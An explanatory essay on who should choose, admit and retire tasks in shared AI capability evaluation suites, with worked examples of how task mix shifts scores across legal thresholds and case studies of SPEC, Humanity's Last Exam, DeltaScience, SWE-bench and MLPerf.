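# Who should decide which tasks count in shared AI capability evaluations

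## What a shared evaluation suite is and why the choice of tasks matters

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The tester gives the model a set of problems, scores the answers and reports a number. Each problem, called a *task*, comes with instructions, an environment to work in (for example, a folder of source code) and a *scoring rule* that turns the model's work into points. An *evaluation suite* is a maintained set of tasks whose results somebody combines and compares across models. A suite is shared when several developers, evaluators or governments rely on it.

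Terminology varies. Many researchers call a suite, or one part of a larger suite, a *benchmark*. *Best Practice* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and "test item" for a single problem. It is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

*BOXBOX* (2026) describes PerfRace, a recent suite of 100 tasks in which an AI agent tries to make a real piece of software run faster. The score on each task is the speed-up the agent achieves, or zero if it breaks the program. The tasks include 30 on developer tools, 25 on data systems, 15 on scientific computing and six on security. Nothing about software requires this split, and someone who cared mostly about encryption would have chosen a different one. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues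 (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's research centre and concluded that no benchmark is neutral.

When a suite covers several skills, someone also has to decide the *weighting*, or how much each skill counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, runs a suite called the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine component evaluations in version 5.0.1, in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) that count 25% each. Someone also has to choose the scoring rule. In a document-reading test that Artificial Analysis described in September 2026, the grading uses 1,275 criteria, and a task counts toward the headline figure only if the model meets every criterion for that task. A model that met 90% of the criteria on every task would score zero under that rule, but 90% if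 partial credit were given.

The *maintainer* is the person or organisation that keeps a suite running and publishes its versions. The *decision body* is the group with authority to admit, change or retire tasks. Artificial Analysis fills both roles for its index. In June 2026 it upgraded three of the index's evaluations, removed one and reweighted the whole index. The roles could also be split, with a university running the servers and a committee of outsiders voting on the tasks.

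A *threshold* is the score at which someone starts to treat a model differently, for instance by imposing a legal duty on its developer.

### A worked example

Suppose a law requires developers to pay for outside safety testing before they release any model that scores 60% or more on a certain suite. The suite has 100 equally weighted tasks, 60 in coding and 40 in laboratory planning. A model that solves 42 of the coding tasks and 16 of the laboratory tasks scores 58%, so its developer does not have to pay for the testing.

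Now the decision body removes 20 laboratory tasks. It might do so because leading models now solve nearly all of them (saturation), because the answers have leaked into training data (contamination), or for some worse reason. The model had solved 8 of those 20, so its score becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and the duty applies. If the body had instead removed 20 coding tasks, of which the model had solved 14, the score would have been 44 out of 80, or 55%.

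| Suite | Coding solved | Laboratory solved | Score, every task equal | Duty? | Score, each category half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | 42 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 58% | No | 55% |
| 20 laboratory tasks removed | 42 of 60 | 8 of 20 | 62.5% | Yes | 55% |
| 20 coding tasks removed | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 55% | No | 55% |

The model solves 70% of coding tasks and 40% of laboratory tasks in every row, so its legal position changes only because the share of coding tasks in the suite changes. If that share is *c*, the score is 70*c* + 40(1 − *c*) per cent, which reaches 60% when *c* is two-thirds. The original suite is just under that, at 0.6. Removing laboratory tasks raises *c* to 0.75, and removing coding tasks lowers it to 0.5. A body that decides the mix of tasks therefore also decides where the legal line falls, whether or not it sees that as its job.

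It is also a little perverse that removing laboratory tasks is what triggers the duty. A regulator worried about biological weapons would presumably care more about laboratory planning than about coding, but the removal leaves that regulator with half as much evidence on laboratory planning.

The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. If each category counts for half of the score however many tasks it holds, the model gets 55% in all three cases. This works because the removed tasks were typical of their category. If the body had chosen to remove laboratory tasks that the model failed, the score would still have risen. Somebody also has to set the category weights, and people can argue over those just as they can over the tasks. If coding gets two-thirds of the weight, for example, the model scores exactly 60%.

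Removing fewer than 20 tasks can also move a model across the line. If all tasks count equally and a model solves 58 out of 100, removing just four that it failed raises its score to 58 out of 96, or 60.4%. A model that solves 62 out of 100 drops below the line if six of the tasks it solved are removed. A developer wants the tasks its model fails removed when the score is used for a public ranking, but wants the tasks its model solves removed when passing a threshold triggers duties.

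Researchers saw that the choice of tasks could change which model ranked first well before shared evaluations had legal weight. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared more than 55 language models on the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE suite. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first.

### How much error each use can bear

People use scores to compare models, to inform companies' own safety decisions, and to trigger legal duties. An error that is trivial when comparing models can be serious when the score determines whether a legal duty applies.

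Someone comparing models needs the ranking to be roughly right but can ignore the absolute scores. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to version 4.0, top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported, but readers could still compare two models on the new scale. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the models that do its grading, and scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed largely the same. Both changes would have caused problems for a law with a fixed threshold of 50.

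Even the order of the models is less stable than most rankings make it look. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models (20 models on most leaderboards) on ten public leaderboards, some of them variants of one another. Oh called a pair's ranking unstable if dropping a fifth of the datasets or fewer would put the lower-ranked model ahead. This was true of 32% of pairs on a speech-recognition leaderboard, 35% on a 57-subject knowledge test and 75% on one version of a time-series forecasting benchmark. On the knowledge test, instability was about as common with all 57 subjects as with only 7, which Oh attributes to how differently the models do on different kinds of task. Still, the usual harm from a wrong ranking is that somebody buys the second-best model, which is usually nearly as good.

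A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs more from a score, though it does not have to rely on the score alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes industry-wide recommendations that set out capability thresholds for stronger protections. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the policy assesses the danger from capabilities and safeguards together, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 presents the evaluations alongside the company's reasons for releasing the model. A company that works this way can treat a score of 58% against a threshold of 60% as a reason to look harder. It can rerun the test, ask biologists to read the transcripts, or set its internal trigger well below the level that worries it, because it considers an unnecessary safeguard less harmful than a missed danger. The company can therefore tolerate a moderate error in the score,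 but outsiders have to trust its judgement.

A legal duty leaves much less room for error. If the duty depends only on whether a score reaches 60%, it applies in full to a developer at 60.1% but not to one at 59.9%, and both are entitled to know in advance which side they will be on. A false alarm imposes cost and delay on a company, which can challenge it in court, while a miss leaves the public without the protection the law was meant to provide. A given model's score therefore has to hold steady from one version of the suite to the next, and the suite also has to rank models correctly.

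NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the questions are only a sample. If the 100 tasks were a random draw from all tasks of that kind, the standard error for the model that solved 58 would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 48% to 68%. That interval probably understates the uncertainty, because real suites are not random draws. A score of 58% therefore does not show that the model's ability is below the line. If the score is instead read only as the share of this particular list that the model solved, the law is enforcing whatever the decision body put on the list.

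*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a suite has worn out, the same score carries less information about the model, so a regulator who relies on the score must also maintain the suite. The EU's AI Act already allows regulators to classify a model using "indicators and benchmarks", a phrase quoted in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). However, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the Act's numerical trigger is an amount of training computation, which does not depend on the choice of tasks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major regulatory framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, so there is no agreed level of danger on which to base a threshold.

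The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose any tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces voluntary draft guidance, also starts with the purpose of testing. This is harder for a shared suite because its users may have different purposes. The Network also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to choose skills that a machine can score easily. A coding task with a built-in pass/fail check is cheap to grade, while a laboratory plan usually needs an expert to read it. A suite built on a budget could easily become weighted towards coding, and in the example above that would determine who owes a duty.

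### Who chooses the tasks today

Usually, whoever writes a benchmark picks its tasks, and then each developer picks which benchmarks to show the public. The best evidence on the developers' choice comes from Baack, Buschek and Bohacek's *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) and their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25. They selected 11 prominent developers, seven Western and four Chinese, and read the primary announcement for each of 139 model releases in 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark the developers mentioned, 231 in all. Twenty-seven releases mentioned none.

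Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. The 63.2% figure slightly overstates how little developers' choices overlap, because it counts obscure and famous benchmarks equally. About three-quarters of announcements included at least one of the five leading general-knowledge benchmarks.

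In the same study, industry employed 43.9% of benchmark authors, universities 39%, and governments 0.4%. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share was 49.3%. Thirty-six benchmarks came at least partly from the developer whose model was tested on them, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

These benchmarks also cover subjects unevenly. GPQA Diamond, a popular set of very hard science questions, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of expert knowledge, is 41% mathematics. Complaints about quality have had little visible effect on use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam that Baack and colleagues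 found came after that report.

The study has several limits. It covers one year, and one author assigned the benchmarks to categories, with the others reviewing the results. The paper discloses that one of its three authors used to work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is among the developers studied. The largest limit is that the study excludes model cards, the technical documents in which companies usually report safety tests. It found no advertised benchmarks for safety issues such as bias or resistance to malicious instructions. This is good evidence of how companies compare models in public, but weak evidence of how they decide whether a model is safe to release.

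*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 reported scores covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so most scores have no second measurement to check them against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) rated 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found large differences in quality, including among those that policymakers rely on.

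Governments have started to run their own shared tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary US programme called AITE, which is due to start testing in summer 2026 on data that developers cannot see beforehand. Outsiders can supply evaluation tasks as well as models, but NIST is accepting only a limited number of each in the first phase while it works out its testing process. It has warned people not to read too much into the early scores because the first version has so few tasks.

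## How a task is proposed, tested and admitted

*Admission* is the decision to add a proposed task to a suite and count it toward the score. NIST is still working out how to handle tasks that outsiders offer to AITE, but other maintainers have made such decisions for years. A thorough procedure has six steps.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | The maintainer publishes the call and outsiders respond | Who wrote the task, who employs them, and whether the maintainer may use the material |
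| Statement of the capability | The proposer | Which skill the task measures, where the problem comes from and how to score a solution |
| Expert review | Specialists who did not write the task | Solutions they reached without seeing the proposer's answer |
| Trial | The maintainer, with models from several developers and some human solvers | Scores from repeated runs, and how often and how fast people succeed |
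| Check for shortcuts and leaks | Engineers who try to earn the points without doing the work | Transcripts, web searches and the results of attempts to cheat |
| Decision and version number | The decision body | Written reasons and a fixed copy of everything it admitted |

A proposal needs to state which capability the task is meant to test, so that people can check later whether it still tests that capability. If a task is meant to test debugging but a model can find the finished fix online, the score partly reflects web search. People as well as models need to try the task, because a task that every model fails may be either hard or impossible, and a human solution is the simplest way to find out which.

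Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, reviewed how researchers build tests for robots and other AI systems that act in real or simulated spaces. They recommend checking whether the tasks cover the intended skills or only those that were easy to generate, whether different people would read the instructions and success conditions the same way, and whether the answers could have leaked, including through AI tools that helped write the tasks. They also conclude that automation mostly shifts the cost of building a suite from drafting tasks to checking them.

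### SPEC's search for programs

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, is a non-profit consortium that dates from 1988. Its members include hardware and software companies, universities and researchers. Its CPU suites measure how fast a computer runs a set of real programs, such as a chess engine, a database and an ocean model, so each program plays the part of a task. SPEC was already paying outsiders for programs in 1997, when one that made it into the suite earned $5,000. The newest suite, which SPEC (2026) released in May, followed a search that opened in February 2020 and took entries until March 2023. SPEC's rules for that search set out six steps:

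1. The submitter describes the program and how people use it, and confirms that SPEC may distribute it. SPEC replies within four weeks.
2. With help from a SPEC contact, the submitter gets the program running in SPEC's test framework, defines what counts as a valid answer, and produces valid answers on at least one Windows and one Unix system. This earns $1,500.
3. The submitter supplies inputs of several sizes, and SPEC measures where the program spends its time. At least 95% must go on computing, as opposed to waiting for a disk, for example. SPEC never waives this requirement. This earns $1,500 or $2,500.
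4. The program has to work on many more machines. If it fails and SPEC blames the program and not the machine, the submitter must fix it. This earns $1,500 or $2,000.
5. The CPU subcommittee decides whether to recommend the program.
6. A separate body within SPEC, the Open Systems Group, makes the final decision. Acceptance earns $3,000.

The burden of proof is on the submitter throughout, and SPEC can drop a program at any point. But SPEC pays submitters for each step they complete, so months of careful work don't go unpaid if the program is dropped. That seems a good way to get people to do the dull parts of admission.

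*SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search brought in 33 candidates, of which 29 reached the selection stage and 24 entered the suite. The committee also looked for programs itself. *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, by the committee's chair, Silber-Chaussumier, counts 70 candidates from both routes and 38 selected. The suite has 52 benchmarks because some programs appear in two versions. If both accounts count candidates in the same way, the committee accepted 73% of the outsiders' programs and 38% (14 of 37) of those it found itself.

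The reasons for rejection are unusually specific. The committee tried four data-compression programs, found they behaved much alike, and kept two. It dropped a solver for optimisation problems because different computers could do different amounts of work to reach the same answer. It rejected a set of NASA programs because they were more than three decades old. It also rejected two popular programs for running AI models. SPEC removes any code written for a particular kind of chip, and without that code each program spent 95% of its time in one inefficient loop, unlike in normal use. The committee excluded most cryptography for a similar reason. Requiring every program to run on every kind of chip is sensible, but it excluded some of the software that buyers care about most.

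SPEC's committee also checks for shortcuts, because a chip or compiler maker could find a trick that speeds up one benchmark and helps nobody else. It gives many programs several different inputs and avoids programs that spend most of their time in a few functions. Committee members come from competing companies, including AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA, and test the candidates on their own products, so each company can notice a program that favours a rival and has a reason to look for one. Every system has to produce the same answer within a set tolerance.

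All of this comes from insiders. Most of Madhav's co-authors work for member companies, so their paper is good evidence of what the procedure is but weaker evidence that it keeps bias out. The procedure is also slow. The search opened more than six years before the release, and AI tasks can go from unsolved to routine in much less time. SPEC offers no formula for converting scores from the 2017 suite to the 2026 one, so users can't carry old results forward, and a score is close to meaningless without a version number.

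### Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answers

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam much faster. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), and the maintainers published a fuller account in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. Each gave a question, an answer, a worked explanation, and their name and institution.

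Before anyone could submit a question, several leading models had to try it. All of them had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that met this standard. Each question then received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who scored it and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the final set from about 6,000 candidates. According to Scale AI, the first public release had 3,000 questions. The current public set has 2,500. The maintainers also keep a private set to detect models that do well only because they have seen the public questions.

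Expert review was the weak point. Many questions were so specialised that the maintainers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, only to judge whether the question met the guidelines. That would be risky in any suite, but it is much riskier in one that admits only questions that models fail.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of those survive. A model that correctly answers one of the 50 faulty questions gets no credit, because its answer doesn't match the key, so all 50 survive too. The suite ends up with 240 questions, of which 50, or about 21%, have wrong keys. In general, if a share *w* of submissions have wrong keys and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

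*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)).

The same 5% share of wrong keys becomes 9.5% if models solve half of the sound questions, and 51% if they solve 95%. The filter therefore gets worse as models get better, even if question writers remain just as careful. Checking the answers after the filter helps a lot. If independent solvers catch four in five of the wrong keys in the earlier example, ten remain among 200 questions, which brings the share back to 5%.

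This sum can be estimated for Humanity's Last Exam, where about 19% of attempts got past the models. If nearly all the questions with wrong keys were among them, the filter multiplied the share of wrong keys by about 5.4, so an error rate of 3% among attempts would have become 16% among the questions sent to reviewers. The estimate is rough, because one question could account for several attempts and reviewers went on to reject more than half of what they received. But it shows that the error rate can be high even when contributors are careful.

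The filter also makes some comparisons between models unfair. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the models that had to fail the questions, so their scores of 2.7% and 4.1% are low partly because of the filter, as the maintainers acknowledge. A model not used in the filtering has an advantage over them. If a law set a fixed threshold on such a suite, every current model would start far below it, however capable it was.

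### The outside audit and the maintainers' reply

FutureHouse audited 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it combined an AI agent that searches the scientific literature with checks by independent experts. Published research contradicted 29% of the official answers, or roughly 93, and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

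The maintainers replied with figures in the *Nature* paper. Before release, they had recruited students from top US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full, and fixed or removed questions after each round. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set, though with a sample of about 200, that figure could easily be off by 5 percentage points either way. In a further review of a subset on biology, chemistry and health, with several experts per question, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count against a question, which the maintainers consider close to FutureHouse's result and method.

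They also argue that outside reviewers misjudged some questions. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask which option is most plausible, but a few reviewers looked for a source that would settle the question without considering the options. In several cases one reviewer knew of something important, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

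That last point is a good argument for using several reviewers, and some of the gap between 18% and 29% probably comes from the counting rule, but 18% is still a lot. If those answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 82%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have memorised the wrong answers in the key. A question based on unpublished experiments may interest researchers, but if only its author can confirm the answer, a company that owes a legal duty because of its score should not have to take the author's word for it.

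Much of the dispute is about who has to prove what. SPEC makes the submitter show that a program works before it counts. Humanity's Last Exam admitted questions first, then relied on critics to report errors through a public bug bounty, with organisers checking each report. That is cheaper and faster, and probably fine for a research benchmark. Corrections have continued since then. *HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a checked and revised version and leaves a set of disputed questions for others to resolve. The exam's maintainers also plan a regularly updated edition called HLE-Rolling.

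### Separating the people who admit tasks

*DeltaScience* (November 2026), a report by the DeltaScience Team, presents 65 research tasks for AI agents in fields from drug chemistry to nuclear fusion. The project divides the work among three bodies. DeltaScience Benchmark, a non-profit, sets the standards, organises expert review, publishes the releases and has sole authority over which tasks are admitted. Playground takes submissions all year, runs automatic checks and a first round of peer review, and handles competitions and prizes. Bohrium supplies the computing and has no part in admission. The roles are split because Playground needs a steady flow of tasks for its competitions, which could tempt it to accept weaker tasks if it also made the final decision.

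Anyone proposing a task must explain where the problem comes from, what scientific aim it serves and how to verify a result. They must also specify the inputs, the limits on software, time and network access, what the agent has to deliver, and the scoring rule. To prevent leaks, the project keeps most of the tasks private and runs the scoring program in a separate environment that the agent can't reach. It also ties every result to an exact copy of the task and its software, and reports new batches of tasks separately from old ones.

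One of the three published tasks shows why reviewers should study the scoring rule as closely as the problem. The agent has to reconstruct the edge of the plasma in a fusion reactor at 212 moments. The scoring program finds the largest error at each moment, then takes the 95th percentile of those errors. Matching an existing program's error of 35.11 mm earns 0.2 out of 1. An error of 33.83 mm or less passes, and 30 mm earns full marks. One submission passed with 33.08 mm even though it was off by 62.53 mm at its worst moment, because the 95th percentile ignores the ten or so worst moments, which an engineer running the reactor might mainly care about.

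The team tried the tasks on 11 AI systems, with five runs each. There were 18 tasks that no system passed, including six on which every system scored zero. Those tasks may simply be hard. Leading systems scored about 22 out of 100 or zero on one materials-design task, but the team has a reference design that meets the goal almost perfectly, so at least that task is possible. The average score on two other tasks was above 87. The team apparently does not require that models fail a task before it is admitted, which avoids the worst of the wrong-key problem.

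The separation looks weaker given who does the work. DP Technology, a Chinese company, employs 13 of the 20 people in the group that wrote and reviewed the tasks, all nine who worked on infrastructure and analysis, and four of the six advisers and leaders. The contributor list puts task authors and expert reviewers in a single group, and two people appear in two groups each. None of this shows that anyone admitted a bad task, and a new project has to find its staff somewhere. But the three bodies are not very independent of one another if the same company employs most of their members. Publishing the names and employers of each task's reviewers would be an easy improvement.

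### Whether developers should propose tasks

AI developers can propose useful tasks because they see their models fail at real work every day and employ people who can turn those failures into good tests. In Baack and colleagues' study, industry employed nearly 44% of benchmark authors, so barring developers from proposing tasks would cut off a large part of the supply. The suite might also miss new skills that only developers have seen so far.

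The obvious objection is that a developer knows the answers to its own tasks. It may have trained its model on them, perhaps by accident, and it can pick tasks that suit it. The model in the earlier example scores 58% on 100 tasks. If its developer replaces 10 of them with tasks the model always solves, and the model still solves 58% of the other 90, its score rises to 62.2%. If the model always fails the 10 new tasks, its score falls to 52.2%. As with removals, a company's preference depends on whether it wants to top a ranking or stay under a threshold. Both kinds of task can look sound to a reviewer.

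SPEC has found a workable middle position. It bars companies, employees of its members and those employees' immediate families from its paid search for programs, but members still take part in the committee's own search. The committee often excludes programs that seem to have been tuned in advance for a member's chips. It also disfavours programs that a member wrote specially for the suite, which was one reason it gave for rejecting a small program based on financial calculations. A member therefore has a better chance if it proposes software that people already use.

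A similar rule would work for AI evaluation suites. A developer could nominate a kind of problem, or a real case such as a bug in public software, and somebody outside the company would then write the final version with different details and a new answer. The developer would have no vote on that task under any voting rule. This would keep the developer from having the answer key, but it would still influence which skills the suite covers. A company that funds the suite or owns its tasks would have far more influence than one that only makes suggestions.

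The maintainer could also publish each model's score with and without the tasks its own developer proposed. If the two scores fell on opposite sides of a threshold, the regulator would know to look more closely. Using only the score without those tasks would be safer, but different developers' models would be tested on slightly different tasks, and a developer whose model scored just over the threshold would have good grounds to complain.

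## How a task is retired or replaced

*Retirement* is the decision that a task no longer counts, either for all new results or for stated uses. The fullest guide to it is *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), which calls retirement "deprecation". The paper mostly covers whole benchmarks, but its seven grounds for deprecation apply just as well to a few tasks in a suite.

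| Ground | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score near the maximum, so the scores stop separating them | GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems) |
| Contamination | Models have seen the tasks or answers in training | Some models can recite the official fixes for certain problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding suite |
| Statistical bias | An unbalanced mix of answers rewards a shortcut | In a test of spotting anomalies, a model scores well by calling everything normal, because most samples are |
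| Annotation errors | Too many official answers are wrong | A review of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed and about 6.5% of questions overall |
| Obsolescence | The skill no longer matters, or models have mastered it | BIG-bench gives unscrambling words as much weight as causal reasoning |
| Invalidated assumptions | The task simplifies real use in a way that no longer holds | Needle-in-a-Haystack asks a model to find one fact in a long text, but real search tools often have to find several and reason over them |
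| Semantic drift | Words or labels change their meaning | A test of spotting offensive comments keeps labels from years ago (a hypothetical case) |

The paper deliberately sets no numerical limits, such as how many errors are too many. The list is meant to work like case law, with precedents building up over time. That seems fine for researchers, but a developer whose legal duties depend on the outcome would want to know the limits in advance.

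*Partial retirement* removes or repairs the faulty tasks and keeps the rest, while *full retirement* ends the use of the whole benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest partial retirement for contamination and statistical bias, because a maintainer can remove the leaked tasks or rebalance the sample. Obsolescence and invalidated assumptions usually call for full retirement. Annotation errors can call for either, depending on how many there are. Removing even a few tasks can move a model's score over a threshold, so partial retirement also needs a new version number and a statement about what happens to old scores.

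The process has three phases. In the *assessment* phase, the maintainer regularly checks the benchmark against the seven grounds, tracks how fast scores are rising, reads published criticism and asks users for feedback. In the *reporting* phase, it writes up the reasons and evidence, lists the affected parts and the dates, names an alternative if there is one, and explains how to read past results. In the *notification* phase, it announces the decision wherever it first published the benchmark, marks the old version much as a journal marks a retracted article, and writes directly to users whose important evaluations may no longer hold.

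Someone other than the maintainer can retire a test. In one of the paper's scenarios, a university group builds a test of whether models can help people make controlled chemicals, then runs out of money. A government safety institute asks the group to retire the test and, after a set period without a reply, retires it itself. The paper suggests that the EU's AI Office could similarly keep lists of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with a way for developers to appeal.

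### Why flawed benchmarks stay in use

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their own models do well, because a change breaks leaderboard continuity and undercuts claims the companies have already made. Maintainers also have reason to resist, to protect their earlier work, their software and their reputation. The paper doesn't measure how strong these motives are, but Baack and colleagues found that most mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse criticized the exam's answers, which fits the argument.

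A legal threshold would add another reason, because a developer that wants to stay below it has no motive to report tasks that reject correct answers.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped build. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asks a model to fix the code. The model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's own repair. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the suite to safety as well as to product comparisons. At the time, the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's internal risk framework.

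On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems. It audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one.

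The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that were missing from the description. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

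OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had struggled to solve, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole suite. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. If no model could solve any of them honestly, a flawless model would score about 84%, only about three points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

The 80.9% score probably came partly from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems had leaked, so it is hard to tell how much of the score came from memory.

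OpenAI itself decided to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and its announcement mentions no outside vote or notice period. It urged other developers to stop too, but could not require it. The research organisation Epoch AI still lists the suite on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, with the label "Flawed", and runs 484 of the 500 problems.

OpenAI recommended replacing the old suite with SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the suite). Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated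 that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it, on 8 July according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

Adding back the lost points would not correct the scores, because some of the faults help models. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination before recommending it, but audited the tests only afterwards. SPEC's procedure requires the audit before admission, and a regulator that has to replace a suite quickly should probably do the same.

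The audits look careful and, to OpenAI's credit, the first one criticised the company's own work. But OpenAI decided when results on the leaderboard stopped counting, even though its own models were ranked there. If a legal duty had depended on SWE-bench Verified, other developers could reasonably have asked why OpenAI got to decide.

### How MLPerf changes its tasks every round

MLPerf is a family of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page promises new results on running models about every six months. Each round is a chance to change the tests. A 2024 version of MLPerf's rules sets out a timetable that counts back from the day when companies submit their results:

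1. At 28 weeks, the working group decides how many tests it can handle.
2. At 26 weeks, it considers members' proposals for subjects to add or drop. It tries to agree in one or two meetings and votes if it can't. It may add at most two tests, and aims for one or none.
3. At 24 weeks, a task force drafts each new test while the group forms an advisory board, preferably of people whose organisations don't submit results.
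4. By 20 weeks, the advisory board has approved the draft, and the working group decides whether to accept it.
5. At 16 weeks the code is complete, and for the last four weeks nobody may change it even to fix a bug.

The preparation takes longer than the gap between rounds, so a group has to start on the next round before finishing the current one. Groups can change the dates but can't skip steps.

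Tasks have turned over quickly in 2026. The June training round added two new language models, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page. The Decoder counted five new tests in version 6.0 of the suite for running models, more than the 2024 limit, though one was a faster-paced version of a test on the DeepSeek-R1 model. New tests also need new checks against cheating. For one of the five, MLCommons (2026) requires a system's average answer length to stay within 10% of the reference, since a system could otherwise look fast by writing less.

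MLPerf can change this often because it reports each test separately and its readers mostly want to compare this year's machines. Companies can also skip tests. The Decoder noted that AMD submitted nothing for two of those in version 6.0, and Koparkar (2026) says in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, a post on NVIDIA's own blog, that only NVIDIA's platform had results on every test in the November training round. A law with a single threshold could not let companies skip tests or start afresh whenever the tests change.

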